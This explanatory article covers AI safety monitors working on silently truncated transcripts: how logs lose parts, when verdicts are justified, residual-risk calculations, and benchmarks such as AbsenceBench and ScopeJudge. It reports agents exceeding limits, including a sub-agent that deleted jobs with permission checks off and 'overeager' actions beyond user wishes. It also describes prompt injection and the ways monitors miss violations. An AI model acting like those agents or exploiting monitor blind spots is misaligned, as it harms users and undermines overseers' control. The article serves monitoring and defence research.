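# How AI monitors should behave when their input has been silently truncated

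## What an AI monitor reads and how parts of it go missing

An AI monitor is a model that reads the record of another AI system's activity and judges whether that activity was safe or permitted. Most of the systems it monitors are agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, running commands, editing files and calling online services. Agents produce far more text than people can read, so the companies that run them have a monitor read it first and people review the cases it flags.

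A monitor sees only the text it receives, and that text is often incomplete. Software between the agent and the monitor shortens long outputs, drops old messages or stops writing at a length limit. Often nothing in the remaining text shows that part of it is missing, and this is called silent truncation. It can lead a monitor to approve a session because the most harmful part was cut, or to raise an alarm over an action that a missing message had authorised. No published study appears to have measured this directly in safety monitors. The evidence comes from related work, much of it on judges, the wider class of models that grade another model's output or conduct against a stated standard, which for a monitor is safety.

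### Transcripts, tokens and context windows

At each step of an agent's session, the model receives the conversation so far and generates text, often with a tool call, which is a request to run a command or query a service. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result, called the tool output. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines the full record as a single sequence that starts with the system's instructions and the user's request, followed by each model output and its tool results in order. Researchers usually call this a trajectory. "Transcript" is a plainer word for the same record, including any messages the user sends later. Agents can also start sub-agents with their own sessions, so *TrajectoryDB* (2026), a proposal for a database of such records, treats them as a tree of sessions. A monitor that receives only the main session cannot see what the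 sub-agents did.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A common rule of thumb is four characters per token, and the research agent in *MTA-Agent* (2026) uses it to estimate the length of its own history. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take in at once. MTA-Agent's default limit is 128,000 tokens, or about half a million characters. An agent that keeps its full history can fill the window quickly because it resends all of that history with every request. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) lists file contents, search results and test logs as contributors to the history's growth, and *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) adds web pages, large data dumps, error traces and repetitive tool responses.

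Designers often limit a monitor's input to far less than its context window can hold, because longer inputs are more expensive and take more time to read. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) gave a judge at most 12,000 characters of each customer-service session, or roughly 3,000 tokens. The monitor in *StopLoss* (2026), a small model that predicts whether an agent is about to fail, is limited to 1,600 tokens. Larger context windows will not end truncation as long as designers set limits like these.

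### Verdicts and errors

In the simplest case, a monitor either flags a session, reporting a violation, or clears it, reporting none. Designers can also let it abstain, reporting that the available record is not enough to decide, or escalate the case to a better-equipped reviewer, such as a person, a stronger model or a monitor with a fuller log.

The miss rate is the share of violating sessions that the monitor clears, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent sessions that it flags. In pilot tests, Anthropic (2025) ran a monitor on synthetic sessions containing subtle attacks and reported that it caught 50% of them, which is a miss rate of 50%, at a false-alarm rate of around 0.1% on internal traffic. At that false-alarm rate, 50,000 innocent actions would produce about 50 alarms for somebody to look into. Designers normally trade the two errors against each other by changing the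 score at which the monitor flags. Missing text can raise either error rate, depending on what the text contained, and changing the threshold does not recover that text.

There is a mathematical version of that last point. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, defines a monitor as a function from one transcript to "approve" or "block" and scores it by balanced accuracy, which equals one minus the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. A monitor that guesses scores one half. Xu shows that no monitor of a single transcript can exceed

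$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the distributions of transcripts from innocent and violating sessions. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of transcripts. It is 0 if innocent and violating sessions produce the same transcripts equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one. Truncation can lower this ceiling and can never raise it, since anyone holding the full transcript could always throw the same text away.

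Real monitors perform well below the best their input allows. Xu tested nine models on invented cases in which an assistant might have revealed another customer's data. When the leak was fully visible, a 20-line program caught every case, but the models averaged 60.9%. Truncation may therefore make no difference to a particular monitor if it was not using the lost text.

### Monitoring before an action and after a session

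Some monitors must approve an action before it runs. In Im's experiments, the agent served customers of a simulated airline and a simulated shop, and a verifier model checked each change the agent wanted to make to the database. Im varied the effect of a rejection. In the mildest setting, the software recorded the rejection but made the change anyway. In an intermediate setting, the agent could revise its request up to two times, and the software then carried out the last version. In the strictest setting, a change that kept failing the check stopped the session. This was the only setting in which an error caused by missing evidence could block a customer's legitimate request outright. A monitor that approves actions before they run always works on an unfinished session, so the absence of later entries is not a defect in its input.

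Other monitors review a session afterwards, which Anthropic calls asynchronous monitoring. They can read the outcome and everything that led up to it, but the harm may already have happened. Anthropic's 2025 arrangements for its coding tool, Claude Code, had elements of both kinds of monitoring. The tool showed unusual commands to the human user before running them, but Anthropic judged this check weak, partly because most users let code changes through automatically. A supervising model also ran on 10% of code edits and commands, for more than 90% of employees. Each time it ran, it reviewed the whole session, so it covered more than a tenth of all actions. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic has extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

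Of the AI monitors described publicly, the one OpenAI described in March 2026 for its internal coding agents has the fullest view. It received everything the agents saw and did, including their tool calls and written reasoning. At the time, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company's strongest model, and the more severe cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. Less than 0.1% of internal coding traffic went unmonitored, most of it from custom or local set-ups.

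That is the standard for measuring the losses below, and it has two limits. First, "everything the agent saw" may not include everything that happened. If a command did damage that no tool output reported, the full transcript does not show it. Second, the small uncovered portion is probably not random, since one would expect custom set-ups to have unusual permissions and tools.

### How the record loses its parts

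The beginning goes missing when software keeps only the latest messages. Im's verifier received the last 20 messages, or only the last 8 if those 20 exceeded 6,000 characters. In one session, a customer proved her identity early on, but five long tool outputs then pushed the text over the limit, and the verifier no longer received the identity check. It rejected her valid requests three times, twice on the ground that nobody had authenticated her, and the agent gave up. Some safety judges receive even less context. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) tested one that received either the current step alone or that step with up to two before it.

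Some designers cut the middle of a transcript, reasoning that the task is at the start and the result is at the end. Im's judge received its long transcripts with the middle removed, and the StopLoss monitor does too.

The end of an input usually goes missing because a program writes until it reaches a cap and then stops. Software can also remove the end deliberately. When MTA-Agent's history exceeds the limit, its software removes the most recent full cycle of reasoning and observation before prompting for the final answer. This trims the agent's own input, but a monitor that receives the same trimmed history will also be missing that cycle.

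Long tool outputs are the most obvious thing to shorten, and the loss is easy to overlook because every message is still in its place. Im's verifier kept only the first 800 characters of each message, which cut off 59.4% of tool outputs in the shop's sessions and 27.5% in the airline's. In one shop session, the field showing that an order was still pending was at character 950 of a 1,304-character output. The verifier rejected a legitimate change to the order five times. From the second rejection on, its stated reason was that the pending status "is not confirmed by the conversation", although the full conversation did confirm it. Im traced this fault in only two sessions and did not measure how much of the verifier's poor overall record it explains.

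A pipeline may also drop every message of one type, for reasons such as cost, privacy or security. For example, the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode is designed to work without tool outputs. A summary can also replace the history, a practice known as compaction, so the monitor reads a description of the events instead of the original record.

Finally, there may be no record at all. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is about Anthropic's latest risk report, describes a case in which an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started sub-agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes that the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record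 to confirm this.

In a related failure at the same company, the transcripts survived but the alarms were lost. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a single setting disabled both the blocking of dangerous biological content and the logging of what the filters would have caught, so the flag log would have been empty for that period. Because the transcripts survived, Anthropic could later run another model over them, which marked 1,197 as high risk, most of them from Anthropic's own teams.

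### Silent, marked and designed omissions

What a monitor can do about missing input depends a lot on whether anything indicates the loss. In silent truncation, nothing does. In a marked omission, the input includes a notice such as "[Result truncated]". In a designed omission, the designers withhold material on purpose, under a rule they know. Real pipelines mix all three freely, and each has awkward cases.

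Im's judge is an example of a monitor with silently truncated input. Its software cut every tool output after 600 characters, and Im describes no marker for those cuts. When the whole transcript passed 12,000 characters, the software also removed the middle and inserted a marker there. Yet the prompt described the input as the full transcript. A single input could therefore contain an accurate marker for one gap, a false claim of completeness, and any number of unmarked cuts to tool outputs. The marker is no evidence that the rest is complete, though it could make the rest seem so. Im's paper gives the limits, but the judge never received the paper.

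The cuts barely affected that judge. When Im had it regrade 120 sessions in full, 57 of which had been over the limit, its verdict changed in 8. On the shortened text, it had passed all 11 sessions in which the agent made a forbidden change to the database, and it still passed 10 of them on the full text. Missing text was therefore not the main cause of its leniency. The verifier, by contrast, rejected valid requests because one field was missing, so the amount of text removed is not a reliable guide to the harm done.

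Even when an omission is marked, the monitor needs a way to deal with the missing content. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges that can explore the agent's environment. In its prompt, "[TRUNCATED_WARNING]" means that only the first part of a page's structure is shown. The judge must assume nothing about the rest and fetch it by interacting with the environment or retrieving a step of the record. It must also give a verdict of true or false. These instructions work for a judge that can fetch what is missing. Most monitors receive a fixed text, and a monitor given the same instructions but no way to fetch the rest would have to guess.

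Deliberate omissions cause errors even when the prompt explains them. One judge in *trajectory-judge* (2026) received only the customer's goal and the agent's final answer. Its prompt explained this and added that being unable to verify something is not evidence of a fault, but the judge still had a false-alarm rate of 0.330. Often, designers leave out tool outputs without mentioning it in the prompt, and the monitor cannot distinguish this from silent truncation.

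Designers accept such omissions, usually to gain coverage. According to ai.rud.is, one of Anthropic's offline monitors read every extended-reasoning output from common agent set-ups, but without the prompts that led to them. A second monitor read prompts and outputs together for 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding set-ups and 0.2% of other internal tool-using traffic. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

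### Two silent cuts in evaluation pipelines

Researchers have documented silent truncation most carefully in their own grading software, after it had already affected their results. These cases involve question answering, not safety monitoring, so their error rates do not apply to monitors, but truncation very likely arises and escapes notice in monitors in the same way.

Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, compared twelve models on questions about Indian financial regulation. The software that saved the models' answers cut them off at 200, 300 or 500 characters, depending on which script produced the row. Of the 4,128 answers that went to a judge, 554 (13.4%) were exactly as long as the cap allowed. A few may have ended there naturally, but it is unlikely that so many did. The judge's software then made a second, undisclosed cut, limiting questions to 600 characters,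 reference answers to 300 and model answers to 500.

Pall removed the second cut and had the judge grade the 449 affected rows again. The verdict changed in 52 of them, about one in nine. Nineteen answers went from wrong to right and 33 from right to wrong, so a uniform correction for harshness or leniency could not have fixed the scores. The study's main pattern held on the 190 questions (of 344) where no model's answer reached its cap. There may also have been a third cut, where a model ran out of its allowance while still writing, but Pall could not measure this from the original logs, which did not record why each answer stopped.

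The other case was nearly mistaken for a discovery. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, asked judges to pick the factual answer from a pair in which the other was false. One judge, GLM, chose correctly 96% of the time in English and 64% in Turkish. The 32-point gap appeared with 50 items and again with 500. Ballı attributed it to the model's limited training in Turkish, then ran a controlled test with false answers written by a different model, on which GLM scored 100%. The effect now seemed to depend on the particular pairing of writer and judge, and Ballı planned to make this the paper's main finding.

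The cause was a five-token limit that the calls writing answers shared with the calls judging them. Five tokens is enough for a judge to reply "A" or "B", but not for a model to write a paragraph. The second writer ran through separate code without this limit. Reading about twenty of the Turkish items by hand was enough to reveal the problem, because the false answers averaged two words. By Ballı's count, 81.0% were the opening of a pleasantry like "of course", and 12.2% repeated the factual answer word for word, so the judge had nothing to choose between. When the writing limit was raised to 300 tokens, GLM's accuracy on the affected writer's items rose from 61% to 100%, though on a smaller set of 80.

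The judge received all the text that existed, because the loss had happened while the text was still being written. Comparing the judge's input with the stored file would have shown a perfect match. The statistical checks failed because they examined only the judge's choices and not the text, so a larger sample made the wrong result more precise without correcting it.

### A deletion in a staging folder

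An invented example shows how such losses affect a safety verdict. A coding agent's session has a transcript of 300 entries. In entry 8, the user allows the agent to delete files only in staging folders, which hold temporary copies for testing. Entry 140, a directory listing returned by a tool, shows that one of the staging folders is a link to live customer data. In entry 212, the agent deletes that folder's contents.

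A monitor with all 300 entries has enough information to flag the session. The deletion was technically permitted, but the agent went ahead with it after learning that the folder was not an ordinary staging folder.

If the software drops the beginning, including entry 8, the agent's routine clearing of other staging folders looks forbidden even though the user had allowed it, and the monitor raises false alarms. The monitor would probably also flag entry 212, correctly but for a reason unrelated to customer data.

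Suppose instead that entry 140 is missing, or that a cap removes the line of the listing that shows the link. The monitor reads a permission to delete in staging folders and then a deletion in a staging folder. Because the two match, it clears the session. This is an unsupported clearance, a verdict of "clear" based on a record that does not settle the question.

If the log stops after entry 200, the monitor doesn't see the deletion. The remaining entries seem to count in the agent's favor, because the monitor reads the permission, then the discovery of the link, and then sixty more entries in which the agent leaves the folder alone.

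These losses also combine. If a verifier with Im's window of 20 messages were asked to approve entry 212 before it runs, it would receive entries 192 to 211 and have neither the permission nor the warning.

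## When a verdict is justified despite missing evidence

A monitor can often reach a sound verdict without the whole transcript. Suppose a rule forbids an agent from ever sending passwords outside the company, and entry 50 shows the agent doing that. The monitor can flag the session even if the software lost every other entry. To clear the session, it would need much more of the record, because the agent could have sent passwords at any step.

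### Sufficient and complete evidence

An incomplete record is sufficient for a verdict if the verdict would be the same whatever the missing part contained. More precisely, let $x$ be the visible record, and let $C(x)$ be the set of full transcripts that the software would have cut down to $x$. Each of these transcripts is either a violation or innocent. If they all have the same label, $x$ is sufficient. If the labels differ, reading $x$ more carefully will not settle the case.

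Taken strictly, this test fails nearly every record with a gap, since almost any gap could hide a violation. A more usable version accepts a small probability of error, $\delta$, and counts a record as sufficient for a label $y$ when

$$\Pr(\text{the full transcript has label } y \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The designers choose $\delta$ based on how much harm an error would do. Silent truncation undermines either version, because a monitor that assumes its input is the full transcript considers only one member of $C(x)$, $x$ itself, and so treats every record as sufficient.

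Engineers in runtime verification, which checks running programs against formal rules, have worked on the same problem for years. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) warns that a monitor that treats a stream with losses as if it were complete may miss a violation or declare a false one. It shows how to bound these errors, given a model of how events get lost. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013) describes the probabilistic approach, which uses a statistical model of the program's usual behavior to fill the gaps and estimate the probability of a violation. Both approaches need some knowledge of the loss. The 2013 paper's example trace marks missing events with a dash, but a silently truncated transcript has no such mark.

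In the one experiment that bears on it, asking language models to imagine missing evidence did not work well. In Xu's tests, one way to check whether the assistant had leaked another customer's data was to repeat the request with different data in that customer's account. Xu told the monitors to imagine this second run and compare it with the first. The imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four possible values. The models mostly repeated the value already in their input, and their verdicts were no better than chance. When given the customer's true stored value and a rule for comparing it, all six models tested scored 100%. Xu built these cases so that the transcript held no clue to the missing value, and real gaps will often be easier to guess.

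A complete transcript can also lack evidence that the verdict needs, and a judge confined to the supplied material cannot obtain it. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls this the closed-world limit. The missing evidence may be the state of the agent's environment, such as the contents of a database or the result of running a code patch, or an outside fact, such as whether a claimed dosage matches current prescribing information. In these cases $C(x)$ has to be a set of possible events instead of transcripts, and restoring every lost entry would not settle the verdict.

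A monitor should abstain when the record is insufficient to support a verdict. When Xu gave monitors that option on cases no single transcript could decide, they abstained 12.6% of the time on average, and no model did so more than 24% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and different models erred in different directions. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the innocent cases.

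### Why a flag usually needs less than a clearance

A monitor can be justified in flagging a truncated session, because a few entries can prove that a violation occurred no matter how much other text is missing. This holds if the violation is an act, the entries are accurate, and nothing else in the session could excuse the act. Clearing the session requires that no violation occurred anywhere in it, which the remaining entries can't prove because a violation could be in an entry the monitor never received.

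*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) formally defines a property as "monotone-witness" if a finite set of events can prove it and no further events can invalidate that proof. The claim that nobody observed a certain sector is not monotone-witness, because a later report of an observation would overturn it. The paper's term for the worst error is a "silent false all-clear", in which the monitor reports no violation and reports its evidence as intact, but the true trace contains a violation. An unsupported clearance is a slightly different fault, since it can be correct by luck.

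The same paper defines three desirable properties of a monitor. A sound monitor never gives a silent false all-clear and never reports a violation that did not occur. A decisive one never answers "unknown", and an available one always answers by its deadline. A monitor can't have all three on an insufficient record, because two sessions with opposite labels produce the same visible text, and a monitor that must choose a label by the deadline will be wrong about one of them. A monitor that answered "unknown" to everything would be sound but useless, so the paper also requires the correct verdict within a bounded delay when no event is missing.

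The weak premise is that nothing could excuse the act. Many rules forbid an act unless the user has allowed it, and the permission may be in the missing part, as it was when the staging-folder session lost its beginning. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model approves or blocks the agent's actions using both kinds of rule. According to Anthropic's documentation, "hard deny" rules block an action whatever the user has said, and the built-in one covers sending data out of the user's environment. A "soft deny" rule, such as the one against force-pushing (overwriting the shared history of a code repository), allows the action if the user has specifically described it, as in "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the repo." A monitor can therefore justifiably flag a hard-rule violation from almost any fragment that shows it clearly, but for a soft rule it also needs the user's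 messages.

Whether a verdict is justified depends partly on whether the monitor is stopping an action or reporting on one. If a monitor finds no permission for a force-push, blocking it is reasonable even if the user gave permission in a missing message, because the user can give it again. But a monitor that reports after the session that "the agent acted without permission" is making a factual claim about messages it may not have received. A visible permission also doesn't justify clearing an action if later messages are missing, because the user may have withdrawn it in one of them.

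For rules that require an act, the asymmetry is reversed. If an agent must check a customer's identity before changing an order, one visible check shows that it complied, but a monitor needs the whole session up to the change to show that it didn't. Im's verifier wrongly treated "no check in these messages" as "no check".

Other overseers make the same mistake. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) classified the reasons models gave for 934 false alarms, cases where they rejected another model's correct work. When the excerpts offered as evidence were not labelled with the option they described, about 60% of the false alarms came from overseers that could not tell what an excerpt referred to. Labelling the excerpts removed this reason entirely. Some overseers still rejected correct work because no excerpt confirmed a requirement, which the paper describes as treating "not proven" as "wrong".

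### The risk left after a session passes

The effect of hidden evidence is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Let $p$ be the share of sessions that contain a violation, and $v$ the share of those violations whose decisive evidence is visible to the monitor. Let $r$ be the monitor's recall on violations with visible evidence, meaning the share of them it flags. We assume the monitor never flags a violation whose decisive evidence is missing, and we ignore false alarms.

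The monitor then catches a fraction $vr$ of all violations and lets $1 - vr$ through. Among all sessions, a share $p(1 - vr)$ are violations that passed, and $1 - p$ are innocent sessions that passed. The residual risk, which is the probability that a session contained a violation although the monitor did not flag it, is therefore

$$\frac{p(1 - vr)}{p(1 - vr) + (1 - p)}.$$

Suppose a monitor with 90% recall reviews 100,000 sessions, 1% of which are violations. When it can see all the decisive evidence, it catches 900 of the 1,000 violations. The other 100 are among the 99,100 sessions that pass, so the residual risk is about 0.10%. If truncation hides the decisive evidence in half of the violations, the monitor catches 450 and misses 550, and the residual risk rises to about 0.55%.

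A better monitor would hardly help in the second case, since even perfect recall on the evidence it receives would lower the residual risk only to 0.50%. Restoring the missing evidence to the original monitor would bring the risk back to 0.10%. Recall measured on complete test cases does not reveal the added risk from missing evidence, because $r$ is 90% in both cases.

The assumptions are rough. A monitor sometimes flags a truncated session for an unrelated reason, which lowers the residual risk. Hidden violations may be more common in truncated sessions, for example because long sessions contain more actions, and then $p$ is too low for them. Ignoring false alarms has little effect on the result. Even if the monitor wrongly flagged 10% of innocent sessions, the 0.55% would only rise to 0.61%.

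Adding text to the input can also raise visibility but lower recall, because it may reveal more decisive evidence while making that evidence harder for the monitor to pick out. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of violations when it sees the full record. A shorter record shows the decisive evidence for only 80% of violations, but the monitor catches 90% of those. The shorter record is better because the monitor catches $0.8 \times 0.9 = 72\%$ of all violations. These figures are invented, but several experiments suggest that the effect is real.

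### When leaving text out helps

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 so that users would not have to approve every action. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that auto mode's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The designers removed the agent's own messages so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. They removed tool outputs because attackers can plant instructions in web pages and files (prompt injection). A separate probe scans those outputs before the agent reads them.

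The designers argue that the classifier rarely needs the missing text. For example, a file might tell the agent to send the user's stored secrets to a web address. If the agent tries to do so, the classifier has enough evidence to block the upload even though it never sees the file, because the user never asked for the upload.

When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool outputs, it performed worse on a set of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic attributes this to shorter transcripts being easier to read and leaving less room for the agent's framing. The post gives no figure for the drop, though, and in a set this small a difference of a few cases could be chance. The classifier had the lowest miss rate when it saw only the tool calls, but without the user's messages it also blocked actions that the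 user had plainly requested.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, and the second makes a slower one, with written reasoning, on whatever the first flagged. The table shows Anthropic's results before and after the second stage.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
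| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The classifier missed about nine of 52 actions (17%), so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user said for consent to the action. The classifier receives the user's messages, so missing text was apparently not the main problem in those cases.

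Leaving out tool outputs still has a drawback, which Anthropic describes as a loss of provenance. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a query result or made it up. The classifier also wouldn't receive the directory listing in the staging-folder example, because that listing is a tool output.

Anthropic found a similar gap when an agent hands work to a sub-agent. The sub-agent's transcript presents the main agent's instruction as if it were the user's message, so everything in the instruction looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task when it is delegated, while the user's actual request is still available. Reading the sub-agent's session more carefully could not replace this check, because the session never contained that request.

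Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports that the classifier now receives a few selected facts about the environment. These include whether the destination of a code upload is public and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the repository's current status. Anthropic added this context, along with new rules on sharing data, after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. The miss rate across both sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic never had access to, the revised classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Some of the earlier misses were therefore probably due to missing evidence, though the new rules may account for part of the gain.

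The classifier still generally does not receive tool outputs. According to Anthropic's documentation, it does not receive command output showing that a repository is public, but it does receive a user's message saying so. This omission now affects many more people because auto mode has become Anthropic's default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code.

*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) is a public benchmark that helps show which parts of the record matter. It contains 100 sessions in which AI agents carried out security tests and were tempted to exceed the limits the user had set. Five professional penetration testers, who had the full record up to each call, labelled all 4,897 tool calls, 7.7% of them as violations. Eight judge models then assessed the same calls with five different amounts of context.

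With only a general policy and the proposed call, seven of the eight judges caught almost nothing (the median recall was 0.5%). Adding the user's request raised recall to between 60% and 94%. The effect of further context depended on the model. Adding the earlier tool calls as well, which brings the input close to auto mode's, raised the share of violations GLM-5.2 caught from 79% to 87% and made its flags more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 81% to 43%, although more of its flags were correct. Four of the eight judges had their best overall score, which combines recall with the accuracy of their flags, when given only the policy, the request and the proposed call. Caldwell and colleagues ran each combination once, so the small differences mean little, but Sonnet 4.6's 38-point drop is large.

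The user's request had a large effect in both systems. Without it, auto mode's classifier blocked too much, while the ScopeJudge models let almost everything through. This is probably because the monitors have different defaults. Under Anthropic's prompt, whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In ScopeJudge, the general policy sets only a few ground rules, and the request contains the prohibitions. Predicting the direction of the error therefore requires knowing the monitor's default as well as what text is missing.

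*How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* likewise finds that current monitors often do better with less information, and calls this the "less-is-more effect".

### Long records and missing tool outputs

A monitor can miss the decisive entry even when it is in the input. In *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026), Martin and Roger tested Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 on sessions in which a coding agent took a subtly dangerous action. The models missed the action 2 to 30 times more often when the session came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity than when it appeared on its own.

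These inputs were complete, so the study measures only the effect of transcript length. In the formula, $v$ stayed at 1 and $r$ fell. For comparison, in the earlier calculation, hiding the decisive evidence in half of the violations raised misses from 100 to 550, or 5.5 times. A complete but very long transcript can therefore increase misses as much as a short one with large gaps. Periodic reminders in the transcript recovered part of the loss, and more reasoning usually did too. The models could also identify some of the more obvious attacks when the transcript ended right after them, so in those cases truncation that kept the decisive entry helped.

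Anthropic's August figures show no such decline for auto mode. In each of 1,053 coding sessions with paid testers, the company replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. The classifier's rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer, while the testers' fell from about 17% to about 5%. Auto mode's short input may partly explain the classifier's steady rate, but the commands were also blatant. Anthropic gives session length as a number of earlier prompts, so it can't be compared with 800,000 tokens.

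*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, August 2026) seems at first to add to the case against long inputs. The study had monitors review an agent's planned actions in batches of one to eight before any of them ran. For each batch with an error in its last action, the monitors also reviewed a version in which only that action was changed, to a correct one. In a simulated shop, Llama 3.3 70B caught 76.5% of the errors when it reviewed one action at a time and 97.0% when it reviewed eight. But its false rejections of correct batches rose from 41.9% to 93.5%, so with eight actions it was rejecting nearly everything. The gap between its catch rate and its false rejection rate was widest with two actions, at 60 points, and shrank to under 4 points with eight. All six monitors tested did best with one or two actions, both in the shop and in a second environment of programs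 that control apps.

The longer batches also contained less evidence. None of the actions in a batch had run yet, so a monitor reviewing eight at once could not see the tool outputs of the first seven, as it would have when reviewing them one at a time. When Han and colleagues restored those outputs, the shop monitor rejected 9 of the 31 correct eight-action batches instead of 29, and the gap between the two rates recovered to 49 points. Adding meaningless filler instead made no difference, and the long batches had fewer tokens than the single actions with their full history. In the shop, then, the experiment mostly measures the effect of missing tool outputs rather than length. In the second environment, restoring the available outputs removed only 38% of the rise in false rejections, and the rest is unexplained.

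The prompt disclosed these omissions to the monitors by marking the actions as not yet run. It also instructed them never to treat a missing output as evidence of an error, and it required a specific fault for every rejection. Even so, the monitor in the shop rejected almost every correct batch of eight actions. One probable cause is that the prompt also required it to trace each important identifier, such as an order number, to an output it could read. With the outputs missing, a correct action could not pass that check. Replacing the missing outputs with predicted ones undid almost none of the damage at eight actions, much as imagined runs failed in Xu's experiment.

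### Planned omissions and accidental loss

Anthropic's results support leaving out a type of text once tests show that the monitor doesn't need it. A length limit removes text by position or size, so it can remove the user's messages, which both auto mode and the ScopeJudge models needed most. Auto mode's designers also know what the classifier lacks and can compensate elsewhere, as they do with the probe and the check at delegation, but they can't compensate for text they don't know is missing.

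A deliberately shortened record may be more vulnerable to further loss. In a full transcript, the agent often repeats the user's instructions in its own messages, and a tool output may confirm what a command did. If the designers have already removed the agent's messages and the tool outputs, losing a single message can remove the only remaining copy of a permission or prohibition.

The long-transcript results don't justify accidental cuts either. A monitor catches more violations on a shorter input only if its better recall on the remaining text outweighs the loss of evidence, and when truncation is silent nobody has measured that loss. Published error rates also apply only to the kind of input on which the developers tested the monitor. If a fault in the logging software hid the decisive evidence for one overeager action in ten, and auto mode's classifier missed all of those, its miss rate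 would rise from 17% to about 25%, though a test on intact inputs would still measure 17%.

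## Whether models notice missing text by reading

If a transcript contains no notice that text is missing, a monitor can discover the loss only by reading what is left. Researchers have tested three relevant abilities. The first is comparison, in which a model has both the original text and a shortened copy and must find what is missing. The second is noticing, in which it has only the shortened copy and must judge whether anything is missing. The third is naming the missing content, which a model without the original can only guess, as the monitors in Xu's experiment did when they imagined a second run.

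Monitors need to notice gaps without seeing the original text, because a monitor that had the original would read that instead. Most published results concern the easier task of comparing an incomplete text with the original. A model that fails at comparison will probably fail to notice gaps too, but one that succeeds may still fail without the original.

### Finding removed lines with the original at hand

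For the *AbsenceBench* benchmark (June 2025), Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues gave 14 language models a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 test cases were poems, sequences of numbers and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). The document and its copy together averaged only 5,000 tokens, and a simple program could have solved every case.

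The benchmark's score, F1, combines two quantities. Precision, $P$, is the share of the listed lines that really were missing, and recall, $R$, is the share of the missing lines that the model listed:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. If a tenth of the lines were missing, a model that listed the whole document would have perfect recall but only 10% precision, so its F1 would be about 18%.

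The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, averaged 71.2% across the three kinds of document. It scored 95.4% on numbers and 87.3% on poems but 30.9% on pull requests. No model scored above 40.0% on pull requests, which are the closest of the three to a coding agent's transcript.

Models found added lines much more easily than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted sentences from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on pull requests. Fu and colleagues reported an average drop of 56.9% from insertion to removal, apparently meaning percentage points. Harry Potter sentences are conspicuous in a code change, so this comparison could exaggerate the difference. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Uncanny Valley*, avoided the problem by inserting invented code into the pull requests. Their three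 models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, still found nearly all the insertions and did much worse on removals.

The size and number of gaps also affect whether models notice them. Fu and colleagues found that models did worse when fewer lines were missing. They suggest that removing more lines creates longer gaps, which a model can fill by continuing to copy from the original until it reaches a line that survived. *No More Free Lunch* (2026), which includes a similar test on a travel book, likewise describes scattered single deletions as hard to find and large continuous gaps as easy. Software that drops the beginning or middle of a transcript leaves one large gap, while a cap on each tool output leaves many small ones, which would be harder to find even if the model also had the full log.

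Published scores for newer models are sparse. In June 2026, the AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed only the original 14 models. The most detailed rerun comes from *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on whether coding agents can rebuild published tests from a description. A model scored 100% on the number sequences and, in one rebuilt version, 98.6% on the poems. On pull requests, it scored 44.7% with the benchmark's original prompt and 23.4% with a more general one.

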